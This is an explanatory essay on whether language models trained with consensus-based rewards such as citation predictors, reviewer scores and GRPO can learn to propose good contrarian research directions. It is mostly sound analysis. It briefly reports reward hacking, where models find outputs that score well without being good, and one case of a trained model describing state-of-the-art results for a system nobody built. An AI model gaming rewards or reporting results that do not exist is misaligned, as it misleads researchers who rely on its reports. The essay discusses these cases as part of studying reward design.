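# Can an AI Be Trained to Make Contrarian Research Bets When Its Rewards Follow Consensus?

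## What is a contrarian research bet, and when would a reward miss it?

A contrarian research bet is effort put into a direction that most of a field thinks unlikely to succeed, by someone who values it more highly than the field does. Scientists have always made such bets, but language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now choose research directions too. They can search a literature, run experiments in code and draft papers, and developers have begun to train them to propose what to study next. In this training, the developer gives each proposal a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring proposals more likely. Many of these rewards are based on other researchers' opinions, for instance through citations or reviewers' marks, so the training may produce models that propose whatever the field already likes.

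The best-known statement of this worry is *The Einstein AI model*, an early 2025 blog essay by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf wrote that developers were building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries", and that a breakthrough needs a system able to ask whether everyone is wrong. He expected models to find elegant mathematical proofs soon, but would not count such a proof as a paradigm shift, because it answers a question that somebody else posed. Fortune (2025) reported his comparison with the game of Go, in which he said that mastering the rules is impressive but inventing such a game is harder. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate science, Ross King (2026) likewise holds that human scientists are still better at picking questions that are important, not just tractable. King notes that a predictive model generally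 works on a problem that people have defined, and that its measure of success also comes from outside the model.

### Consensus, taste and disagreement

Consensus here means the field's average estimate, at a given date, of how promising a research direction is. The date matters because the same direction can be contrarian in one decade and standard in the next.

Research taste is the ability to choose problems, approaches and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort. Published definitions differ mostly in how they judge worth. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes taste as judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) stresses that the choice comes before there is any checkable objective. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026)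 defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, measured by expected citations. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a model by how closely its proposals match what human researchers later published.

These last two measures include the community's verdict in their definition of taste. A model that made a correct contrarian bet would lose points on them until the field agreed, and on a test with a short horizon it would appear to lack taste. The definition used here therefore uses the phrase "turn out to be worth the effort" and leaves out the field's opinion.

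A contrarian bet is also easy to confuse with a novel one. Kanke had six language models propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. Kanke also asked the models, given only the paper, to list the follow-up experiments they would propose. Of the 415 proposals, 44% matched something on these lists of obvious follow-ups, yet most of the matching ones were still new, because a literature search found no close prior work. Of the 194 experiments that model auditors judged sound, valuable and new, only 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewers thought few researchers would list. Even those 73 need not be contrarian, because a researcher who would never have thought of an experiment may still think it an excellent idea on hearing of it.

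A research bet is contrarian when the chooser's estimate of its value differs from the field's. Contrarian bets are often risky and often neglected, but neither property makes a bet contrarian. If everyone in a field gives a project a 5% chance of success and the chooser agrees, the project is risky but not contrarian. Similarly, few people may work on a direction because it is expensive, dull or hard to publish, even though most of the field would admit that somebody ought to do it.

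One can get a model to disagree with researchers' recommendations without training it to be right when it disagrees. Trehan and Chopra showed eight language models the results of a research project and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. The models chose the borrowed step on 15% to 36% of the 80 pairs, depending on the model, and made the same choice whichever option came first. Trehan and Chopra point out that the borrowed step could be the better one, so these choices can't be counted as errors.

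To assess the value of departing from the field, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. Experts who did not know where each text came from gave the lowest ratings to proposals with no counterpart among the human papers. Zhong and colleagues took this as a sign of weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities, which is probably right for most of these proposals. But the experts belong to the field, and their ratings of an idea's expected success reflect the field's estimate, so a good contrarian bet would have scored badly too.

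### How a model learns to propose research

A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different texts. Suppose the prompt holds the title and abstract of a paper and asks for a follow-up idea. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes a group of ideas in answer to the prompt.
2. A scoring procedure gives each idea a number, its reward.
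3. The training program compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that ideas above the average become more probable and ideas below it less so.

The usual method for steps 3 and 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and uses the group's average as the yardstick. If idea *i* gets reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

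*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage raises the idea's probability, and a negative one lowers it. To keep training stable, a clipping rule removes any gain from changing an idea's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

Under this formula, the model learns only from differences in reward within the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) notes that when every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem except through the penalty. Likewise, when two research ideas get equal rewards, the reward does not push the model towards one over the other, however else they differ.

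A model must also produce an idea before a reward can reinforce it. If it writes a certain unpopular idea once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 tries contains that idea about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. Even when a rare idea appears, training may not make it much more likely. In experiments on theorem proving, He and colleagues found that GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that the model was already likely to write, and almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct ones, even with a perfect check on correctness. So a model can stay conventional because its reward doesn't favor good unpopular ideas or because it hardly ever writes them, and the two problems need different remedies.

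The reward in step 2 can come from a reward model, trained to predict a judgement. The developer collects comparisons, such as which of two answers a person preferred or which of two papers gathered more citations, and trains a model to predict the winner. That model can then score ideas nobody has judged. In Tong and colleagues' tournament, a judge model compares every pair of ideas in a group, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four ideas there are six comparisons, and a consistent ranking gives rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These rewards preserve the order of the ideas but not the size of the gaps between them. The tournament also requires a winner when two ideas are equally popular, so something other than popularity, perhaps the wording, must decide the match.

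A verifier, by contrast, checks a result without relying on opinions. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows, and a unit test runs a program and checks its output. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded a model for mathematics and code by comparing final answers with known ones and running programs against test cases. The company avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. For general requests, where no such check exists, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Choosing a research direction looks more like the general requests than like the mathematics, because a verifier that can confirm a proof cannot by itself determine whether the theorem deserved a year of work.

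### A model with two parts

One can make the worry about consensus precise with very little mathematics. Let *V* be the true value of pursuing an idea and *C* the field's estimate of it. Call the difference *U*, the part of the value that the field does not see. Then

*V* = *C* + *U*.

*U* is positive for an underrated idea and negative for an overrated one. Suppose the reward measures only *C*. Two ideas with the same *C* then get the same reward, and therefore the same advantage, even if their values of *U* are far apart, so the AI learns nothing about *U* from this reward. More data doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of *C*.

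In this example, the field rates idea A at 0.6, its true value. It rates ideas B and C at 0.2 each, but B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0.1. The last three columns give the GRPO advantages for a group of these three ideas when the reward is the field's estimate, unpopularity (one minus the estimate), or the true value.

| Idea | Field's estimate *C* | Unseen part *U* | True value *V* | Advantage, rewarding *C* | Advantage, rewarding 1 − *C* | Advantage, rewarding *V* |
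|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | +1.41 | −1.41 | +0.34 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 | −0.71 | +0.71 | +1.02 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −1.36 |

Rewarding consensus leads the model to choose idea A, worth 0.6, and miss B, worth 0.8. Rewarding unpopularity instead pushes the model away from A, but as strongly towards C, worth 0.1, as towards B. A model that picks between B and C at random gets (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 on average, which is less than the 0.6 it gets when consensus is rewarded.

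The example is favorable to contrarians. If the field's estimates were right on average, its two unpopular ideas would have a mean value of 0.2, but their mean is 0.45. Rewarding unpopularity still loses, even though this field undervalues unpopular ideas as a group.

The field rates B and C the same, so its opinion can't help the model tell them apart. The model needs information about the world, though that information need not be perfect. If some signal picks B over C with probability *q*, following it yields 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which exceeds A's 0.6 once *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A signal that is right 60% of the time would give the model real knowledge that the field lacks, but the model would still do better to choose A.

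### Why most contrarians are wrong

So far the unpopular ideas have included one good idea for every bad one, which is probably far too generous. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post on how to be a usually right contrarian, starts from the premise that consensus beliefs tend to be correct, so people who seek glory by backing contrarian claims usually fail. We mostly remember the contrarians whom the world later agreed with.

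There is some evidence that a field's pooled opinion helps predict which findings are reliable. *Predicting replicability* (2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when others repeated the studies. The researchers traded in prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as the group's estimate of an event's probability. The markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications. Someone who always bet against them would have been right only about 28 times, so a successful contrarian would have needed to know which forecasts were wrong.

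It is less clear how far the result applies to research directions, because whether a line of work will flourish is a broader question than whether a particular finding will replicate, and it has no definite answer. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) argues that neither citation data nor peer-review verdicts reliably identify which lines of research will start a field's next cycle. A field could well be good at judging ordinary claims but poor at judging the rare ones that contrarians care about.

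The chooser needs much stronger evidence when good unpopular ideas are rare. Suppose that only one unpopular idea in ten is like B and the other nine are like C. A random pick is then worth 0.17 on average. To do better than idea A, the chooser must still be at least 71% sure of holding a B. If Bs and Cs were equally common, evidence 2.5 times as likely to appear for a B as for a C would be enough. When only one in ten is a B, the evidence must be about 22 times as likely, and a model's hunch that its field is wrong is far weaker evidence than that.

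The strongest reply is that payoffs in research are very unequal. Wolf holds that rare paradigm shifts account for most of scientific progress over a century and that the rest is mostly noise. If idea B were worth 8 rather than 0.8, a random pick from the pool of ten would be worth 0.89 on average, and blind contrarianism would beat choosing idea A. The case against rewarding unpopularity therefore depends on how large the largest successes are and whether the field has already allowed for them. *C* estimates value, not the chance of success, so a field that understood long shots would already rate them higher. Even if B were worth 8, the chooser would gain far more by knowing which idea is B than by picking at random.

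Hanson also describes an exception to the rule that contrarians lose. The consensus views of different fields sometimes contradict each other without researchers in either field noticing. At least one of the fields must then be wrong, and an outsider who has learned both can often judge which. Because researchers frequently reject corrections from outside their field, the outsider can be contrarian in one field while relying on the established results of another. In the small model, one field's *C* is evidence about another field's *U*. By contrast, the third type in *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, another post on the same blog, simply embraces "contrary vibes", as an AI rewarded for unpopularity would.

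Hanson credits the cross-field method with much of his best work, but its record is open to dispute. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* examines several contrarian claims that seemed persuasive at first and finds that they fail on closer study. One is Hanson's scepticism about medicine, which the essayist would bet at nine to one is wrong. A few cases chosen by one writer cannot establish how often contrarians are right, but they do suggest that someone with a good general method for finding a field's mistakes can still make mistakes of their own.

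### Where information about *U* could come from

To learn which unpopular ideas are good, a model needs that information somewhere in its training. The information could get there in three ways.

The reward could be measured later, since a field may dismiss an idea today and accept it in fifteen years, and a score taken then would capture much of the value that is missed now. Tong and colleagues define impact as the sum of expected citations over an unlimited number of years, which in principle counts a late success in full. But training has to stop the count at some point, and they acknowledge that some papers gather few citations at first and become highly influential later. A longer count also delays the reward. Trehan and Chopra add that citation measures reflect authors' visibility and venues' prestige as well as the quality of the work.

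A second possibility is to base the reward on real outcomes. If the system runs the experiment or checks the proof, the result does not depend on what anybody expected. Ideas B and C then get different scores, however unpopular they both are. But someone must first turn the research direction into something measurable within a budget. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that systems trained where rewards are easy to compute may strongly favour directions that are easy to quantify, whatever their intrinsic worth. Such a bias would not necessarily favour consensus.

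The model could also generalise from past cases. Some ideas that scientists in the field rated low later succeeded, though many more failed. If the two groups differed in ways people could have recognised at the time, a model trained on both might apply the pattern to ideas whose outcomes are still unknown. Hanson's contradictions between fields are one candidate for such a pattern. But the successes may have had little in common except that they succeeded, in which case the model would have no pattern to learn.

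The worry about obedient students assumes that every reward available for training a model to choose research tracks consensus. That would be true if citations, reviewers' scores, experimental results and proof checks all measured only *C*. But there is no reason to assume that all four are alike in this respect, and a reward that includes even a little *U* differs from one that includes none. The test for each is whether idea B would score higher than idea C, and by enough to make up for how rarely ideas like B come along.

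## Do citations reward what a field already favours?

Researchers who cite a paper have usually used it, argued against it or at least felt obliged to mention it, so a citation records something they did with the paper and not just their opinion of it. Citations also arrive after publication and from anyone who writes papers, so the count may differ from the field's estimate *C* on the day the paper came out. How much the count reflects *U* depends largely on how long one waits before counting.

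### A reward made from citations

The fullest attempt so far is Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF), which Tong and colleagues built on their citation-based definition of taste. One model, Scientific Judge, compares papers, and another, Scientific Thinker, proposes new ones.

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Without this matching, a model could score well just by picking older papers or papers from crowded fields. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

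The Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO adjusts the model accordingly. The Thinker then receives the title and abstract of a recent paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The Judge scores these in a tournament of 28 comparisons, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. This stage uses no real citations, so the Thinker's reward is a prediction of how many citations an unwritten paper would attract.

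Even before the reward has any effect, the Thinker is writing follow-ups to work that the field has taken up, because all 4,000 papers in its training set were highly cited papers from 2025. The prompt does allow it to abandon the original problem.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The table gives results for the larger Judge, which has 30 billion parameters. A pair counts as correct only if the Judge picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

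| Test pairs | Which paper counts as better | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs like those in training | More citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs from 2025 | More citations by July 2026 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 conference submissions | Higher reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs with online attention scores | More attention in news, social media and similar outlets | 78.1% | 86.3% |
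| 160 pairs of biology preprints | More citations | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The result on 2025 papers shows that the Judge can predict citations it could not have seen in training. But those papers were between 7 and 18 months old when Tong and colleagues counted their citations. The test therefore measures whether the Judge can predict which new papers will gain citations quickly, and it would count a paper with delayed recognition as a failure.

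The submissions in the third row went to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The Judge had trained only on citations, yet it predicted reviewers' scores even better than it predicted citations. This suggests that citations and review scores reflect much the same things. One is surely quality, since a muddled paper tends to do badly on both, and another is probably the field's current taste. The test can't separate the two. It is also an easy test, because Tong and colleagues dropped the half of the submissions on which reviewers disagreed most, along with the half whose reviewers were least confident, and then kept only the top and bottom tenth by score. One would look for contrarian work among the papers that divide reviewers, and few of those can have survived this filter.

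Fame and fashionable subjects can't account for all of the Judge's skill. Tong and colleagues built one set of pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and another in which the two abstracts were close in meaning. Training raised accuracy on these sets by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

The evidence on the Thinker is weaker. Three language models compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and the trained version won 81.5% of the time. They judged the ideas on the same question that had produced the reward, which was which paper would be cited more. No person rated the ideas or carried them out. Tong and colleagues also trained a Thinker using an ordinary language model as the judge, one that had not been trained on citations, and this Thinker won 73.0% of the time. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50%, so 23 of the 31.5 points gained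 did not require citation data. Those 23 points may partly reflect learning to write the sort of abstract that language models prefer. Training the Judge on citations added the other 8.5 points, or 12.5 points when the ideas followed up papers from later in 2025.

### Two other citation rewards

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that the two papers in an RLCF pair may address different problems, which leaves the Judge sensitive to phrasing and popular topics. Their reward model instead takes a research goal and an idea for reaching it. They extracted about 100,000 goals and ideas from computer science papers published from 2010 to 2024, divided each paper's citations by its age, and sorted the papers into five classes, from about 0.3 citations a year or fewer to 40 or more. The model predicts the right class 48.0% of the time and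 is within one class 90.6% of the time. The reward for a new idea is its predicted class, converted to a scale from 0 to 5.

Fixing the goal should make it easier to tell a good solution from a bad one. But much contrarian research begins with the choice of goal, and a model given a fixed goal can only disagree with the field about how to reach it.

By majority vote, three language models judged 51.7% of the trained model's ideas impactful when comparing each with the published idea for the same goal, up from 30.7% before training. The strictest of the three accepted 19.9% and the most lenient 81.8%, so the absolute level means little, but the share rose for all three. Asked for a way to detect fake faces shown to a camera, the trained model described a system that achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmark datasets, though nobody had built it. This is only one example, and Kale and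 colleagues had tried to keep results out of their training descriptions, but a model can easily learn to report results that don't exist when its score depends on resembling successful papers and no one runs the experiment. Kale and colleagues warn that citations may reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant research paradigms.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, are more hopeful, and argue that a citation reward can correct reviewers' conservatism. They first trained a small language model to imitate reviews of machine-learning papers. They then rewarded it for giving ratings that matched each paper's citations, which they standardised to a two-year window. If *r* is the model's rating from 1 to 10, *c* the number of citations, and *ĉ* equals *c*/5 with a ceiling of 10, the reward is

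*R* = 10 − 1.8 × |*r* − *ĉ*|, plus 4 if *c* is above 150 and *r* is at least 7.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the reviewers' ratings. The model rated 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers at least 7, while reviewers had rated only 1.8% that highly. Rasool and colleagues think this suggests that training reduced the "conservative underestimation of novel or unconventional work".

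They measured citations, however, not novelty or unconventionality. Their leading example is MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text. Reviewers for ICLR 2024 gave it 5.25 on average, ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it had 1,618 citations by December 2025. A paper cited that quickly was popular with its field almost at once, so the example shows that a few reviewers can misjudge what their field will like. Showing whether reviewers are also biased against unfamiliar ideas would take different evidence.

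The formula itself trains the model to give low ratings to papers whose citations come late. Suppose a paper has five citations after two years, which makes its *ĉ* 1, and becomes a classic a decade later. If the model rates it 8, the formula gives −2.6, which Rasool and colleagues raise to their minimum reward of 1. If the model rates it 1, the reward is 10.

### How citations have treated unusual papers

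Studies of papers by human scientists suggest that unusual ones gather citations more slowly than others, so a reward based on a short citation window would probably be biased against them. If slow starters were a random sample of papers, the short window would add noise to the reward but no bias.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 articles published in 2001 across all fields. They listed every pair of journals in each article's references and checked whether any earlier paper since 1980 had cited the two together. A new pair scored higher if the two journals had rarely been cited alongside the same other journals. On this measure, 89% of articles had no novelty. In their 2016 summary for LSE, *Bias against novelty in science*, they call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1% of its field.

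Highly novel papers had more variable citations, with more failures as well as more successes. In another summary, for Social Science Space (2016), the researchers wrote that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of becoming a top 1% paper than comparable papers with no novelty. According to the LSE summary, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited in the first three years and more likely from the fourth year on. The researchers add in an article for VoxEU that moderately novel papers did worse in citation windows shorter than five years and had a clear advantage only in windows of nine years or more.

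One of their examples is a 2004 paper on imaging brain tissue by repeatedly shaving off a thin slice and scanning the surface beneath. It cited a materials science journal alongside journals in neuroscience, cell biology and physiology. The paper later helped researchers trace the connections between neurons, but it did not enter the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

Wang and colleagues also found that the extra citations came from other fields. In their home fields, novel papers were no more likely than others to be highly cited. *C* is the home field's estimate. A reward that counts citations from all fields also reflects outsiders' opinions, so it may capture some of what the home field misses.

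To screen out trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair of journals only if a later paper reused it within three years. That condition may exclude some novel papers that nobody followed up, which would make novelty look more rewarding than it was. However, their main results held when they varied such choices.

Citations can favour some novelty over a medium window. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) compared the journal pairs in 17.9 million papers with the pairs expected by chance. It classed a paper as a hit if its citation count over eight years was in the top 5%. The hit rates for papers from the 1990s were:

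| | Some unusual combinations | No unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly very conventional references | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional references | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Training a model on eight-year citations would therefore reward it for adding an unusual element to otherwise familiar work. There would be much less reward for work that is unusual throughout, since those papers became hits hardly more often than the average paper. Uzzi and colleagues found the highest impact among papers that were more conventional than 85% to 95% of others. A familiar project with one unusual element may be excellent research, but most of its field would probably be happy to back it.

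All these figures cover only completed papers. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and distinguished papers that introduced new chemicals or new links between them from papers that worked on known ones. Innovative papers were more likely to have high impact, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. A reward model trained only on completed papers has no data on projects that failed before they could be written up. In this one respect, a citation-based reward overvalues risky ideas, because it estimates how many citations an idea would get if it worked.

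Delays can also be far longer than nine years. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers by how long they went unnoticed and how sharply their citations then rose. They found a continuous range of delays rather than a few freak cases, and researchers in another discipline eventually picked up many of the papers with long delays.

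### Two years or fifteen

Three invented papers from the same subfield and month can illustrate what a model would learn from different citation windows. One is popular from the start, one is a sleeper that the field recognises late, and one is a dud.

| Paper | Citations after 2 years | Citations after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 20 | 100 |
| Sleeper | 4 | 200 |
| Dud | 4 | 10 |

Under the RLCF rules, two-year counts produce two training pairs, and the popular paper ranks higher in both. The sleeper and the dud are tied, so they form no pair, and the Judge learns nothing about how to tell them apart. It also wrongly learns to rank the sleeper below the popular paper. Fifteen-year counts produce three pairs, and the sleeper ranks higher in both of its pairs, so the labels now reflect *U*. Dividing by age, as Kale and colleagues do, loses part of this gain, because the sleeper averages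 13.3 citations a year over fifteen years and the popular paper 6.7, and both fall in the same middle class.

A long window still isn't enough if sleepers are rare. Suppose there are nine duds for every sleeper and nothing in the abstracts separates them. The Judge then does best by always choosing the popular paper over an unusual one, which is right nine times in ten. This is true even if the sleeper eventually collects 2,000 citations, which would raise the average for unusual papers to 209, more than twice the popular paper's 100. A pairwise label records which paper won but not by how much, so it penalises bets that usually fail and occasionally succeed enormously. The Thinker's tournament has the same defect, and Rasool and colleagues introduce a similar one by giving every paper above 50 citations the same target rating. Since Wang and colleagues found that novel papers have more variable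 citations, ignoring the margin could matter as much as the length of the window.

The RLCF labels mix short and long citation windows. The Judge's instructions give the date as December 2025, and if the counts are from about then, a pair from 2010 has about fifteen years of citations and a pair from 2024 about one. The older pairs should therefore include some papers that were recognised late. But when the Judge compares two papers from 2005, it may rely on later literature in its training data that shows which became famous. Tong and colleagues ruled this out by testing on papers published after the underlying models' release, but those papers are too recent to have been recognised late. For a model released in 2025, a fifteen-year test without this problem would have to wait until 2040, unless someone trained a model only on older text.

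Waiting fifteen years to count citations also means that only papers from 2011 or earlier can be used today, and these predate the methods behind current language models. A Judge trained on these papers might learn what underrated papers looked like in 2005, which would help only if underrated papers still look similar.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

Flawed labels do not always limit the model that learns from them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in online chess games between players below a certain rating. Models trained with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500, although they had only imitated weak players and received no reward for good moves.

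The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable output. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. If weak players each blunder in their own way but many find the sensible move, the most likely move is the sensible one, and the model in effect plays by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that copies the players' full mix of moves can't beat the best of them. In their games, most of the gain came from a few positions where majority voting avoided a serious mistake. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, probably because stronger players' moves were less varied.

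Something similar should happen with citations. Any one paper's count depends partly on luck, and a Judge trained on 720,341 pairs can average much of that luck away. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned models together were right on 56 of 89 pitches for management research, while the majority vote of 48 experts was right on 37. So a model trained on a community's records can predict the community's verdict better than a panel of its members can, but a contrarian needs to know when that verdict is wrong.

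The algebra is short. Suppose each researcher's estimate of an idea equals *C* plus a personal error that is zero on average, with standard deviation *s*. The average of *n* independent estimates then differs from the true value *V* by a typical amount of

√(*U*² + *s*²/*n*).

Adding researchers shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. For idea B in the earlier example, *U* was 0.6. If *s* is 0.3, one researcher's typical error is 0.67, and averaging the estimates of a hundred researchers only reduces it to 0.60.

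A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single voter. If 101 researchers each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if a shared misconception lowers each one's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%. Good contrarian bets are found where most of the field is mistaken, so a model that amplifies the majority view will miss them more often than a typical researcher would. Zhang and colleagues write that their effect gives no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

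Panels of language models, like those that judged ideas for Tong and for Kale, have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the median correlation between errors in repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and a vote of three samples barely reduced the losses. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions, and when the majority was wrong, the correct answer was often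 not among the 16. These questions have known answers, and models' errors about research directions may be less uniform, but agreement among three language models is still weak evidence that an idea is good.

A model can also surpass its sources without averaging their answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up to the chess work, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts by simulated experts writing about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, and they describe two ways to surpass sources that do not require independent errors. A model can learn to follow the relevant specialists on each topic, provided that people write more about what they know. It can also combine facts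 when no single expert knows them all, for instance when one knows the first step of a chain and another knows the second.

Either route could lead a model to *U*. Combining facts held by different people resembles Hanson's method of looking for contradictions between fields, and following specialists might mean relying on the few who already work on an unpopular idea. But the model would get this knowledge from the texts it reads, not from the citation reward. If it found an underrated idea this way and the Judge predicted few citations for it, the idea would lose its matches and GRPO would make the model less likely to propose it again.

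## Do reviewers and expert raters mark down unfamiliar ideas?

Reviewers can score a proposal within weeks, so their scores are a more convenient reward than citations. But they have no results to judge yet, so their scores are close to a direct measurement of *C*, the field's estimate. If reviewers also distrust unfamiliar ideas, *C* will be too low for new ideas as a group, and an AI trained on the scores will learn to avoid such ideas.

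### Novel proposals in a grant competition

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such distrust in a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned, anonymized proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total.

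To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature, and ranked the proposals by that share. In a straight-line fit, scores fell by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation, from the least novel proposal to the most novel. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the fall.

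Researchers who worked closest to a proposal's topic scored it about a point lower than those who worked furthest from it. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so this difference supports a causal claim about expertise. Novelty can't be assigned at random, so for the novelty result Boudreau and colleagues had to compare different proposals while adjusting for topic, length and the author's publication record. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the scores. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really have had lower expected results.

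Reviewers who mark down all novel ideas by a similar amount would do much less harm to an AI's training than reviewers who can't tell the good ones from the bad. In the earlier example, idea A is worth 0.6, B 0.8 and C 0.1, and only A is familiar. If reviewers subtract 0.3 from anything unfamiliar, B scores 0.5 and C scores −0.2. The AI would wrongly prefer A to B, but it would still learn that B is better than C, and a developer who knew the size of the discount could add it back. If reviewers instead give both B and C 0.2, adding back a fixed amount would still leave them tied.

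There is some evidence for the more serious problem. Wang and colleagues found that citation counts vary more among novel papers than among others. If reviewers could foresee which novel proposals would do well, their scores for novel proposals should vary more too. They did not in the medical school's competition. Boudreau and colleagues ask whether evaluators can see that a novel project might turn out unusually well.

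Journals seem to treat novel work more favourably. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021) found that reviewers at the top journal in its sample neither favoured nor disfavoured novel manuscripts, while the journal's editors strongly favoured them, even among manuscripts of similar quality. The study later grew to cover 49 journals. Wadley's university news report, *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty*, adds that journals favoured novel work that was "well situated in the existing literature". Such work sounds much like the familiar projects with one unusual element that did best in citations.

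The two results are compatible. A manuscript reports what happened, so its reviewer can see whether an unfamiliar idea worked, while a grant reviewer has to guess whether it will. An AI that proposes research directions is in the same position as a grant applicant, because raters judge its ideas before anyone has tested them.

### When a low score is accurate

One defence of reviewers is that most unfamiliar ideas are bad. In the earlier pool, which had nine Cs for every B, the average unfamiliar idea was worth 0.17. If reviewers had given every unfamiliar idea 0.2, they would have been slightly generous, yet a study like that of Boudreau and colleagues would still have found that novel ideas got low scores.

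There is also good evidence that grant reviewers can tell which proposals are more promising. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports an analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists rank applications on a 100-point scale. Two economists followed more than 130,000 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. A grant with a score 10 points worse was 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent. The economists adjusted for applicants' past publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the scores reflected more than reputation. Another economist, Lars Lefgren, concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue". The link was strongest for the rarest successes, with a score about 10 points worse going with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by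 citations. This counts against the view that panels pick safe projects and miss the exceptional ones.

But all of these grants had won funding, and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced. Success was also measured mostly by citations, which reflect tastes that the reviewers share with the rest of their field. And the scores are of little use for predicting how any single grant will do. Among applications ranked in the top 20%, the ranking accounted for only about 1% of the variation in output.

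About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and most of these probably got money only because officials made an exception. In this group, grants with worse scores received more citations, which suggests that the officials had information the panel had missed or ignored. The officials were making contrarian bets of a sort, but very selectively.

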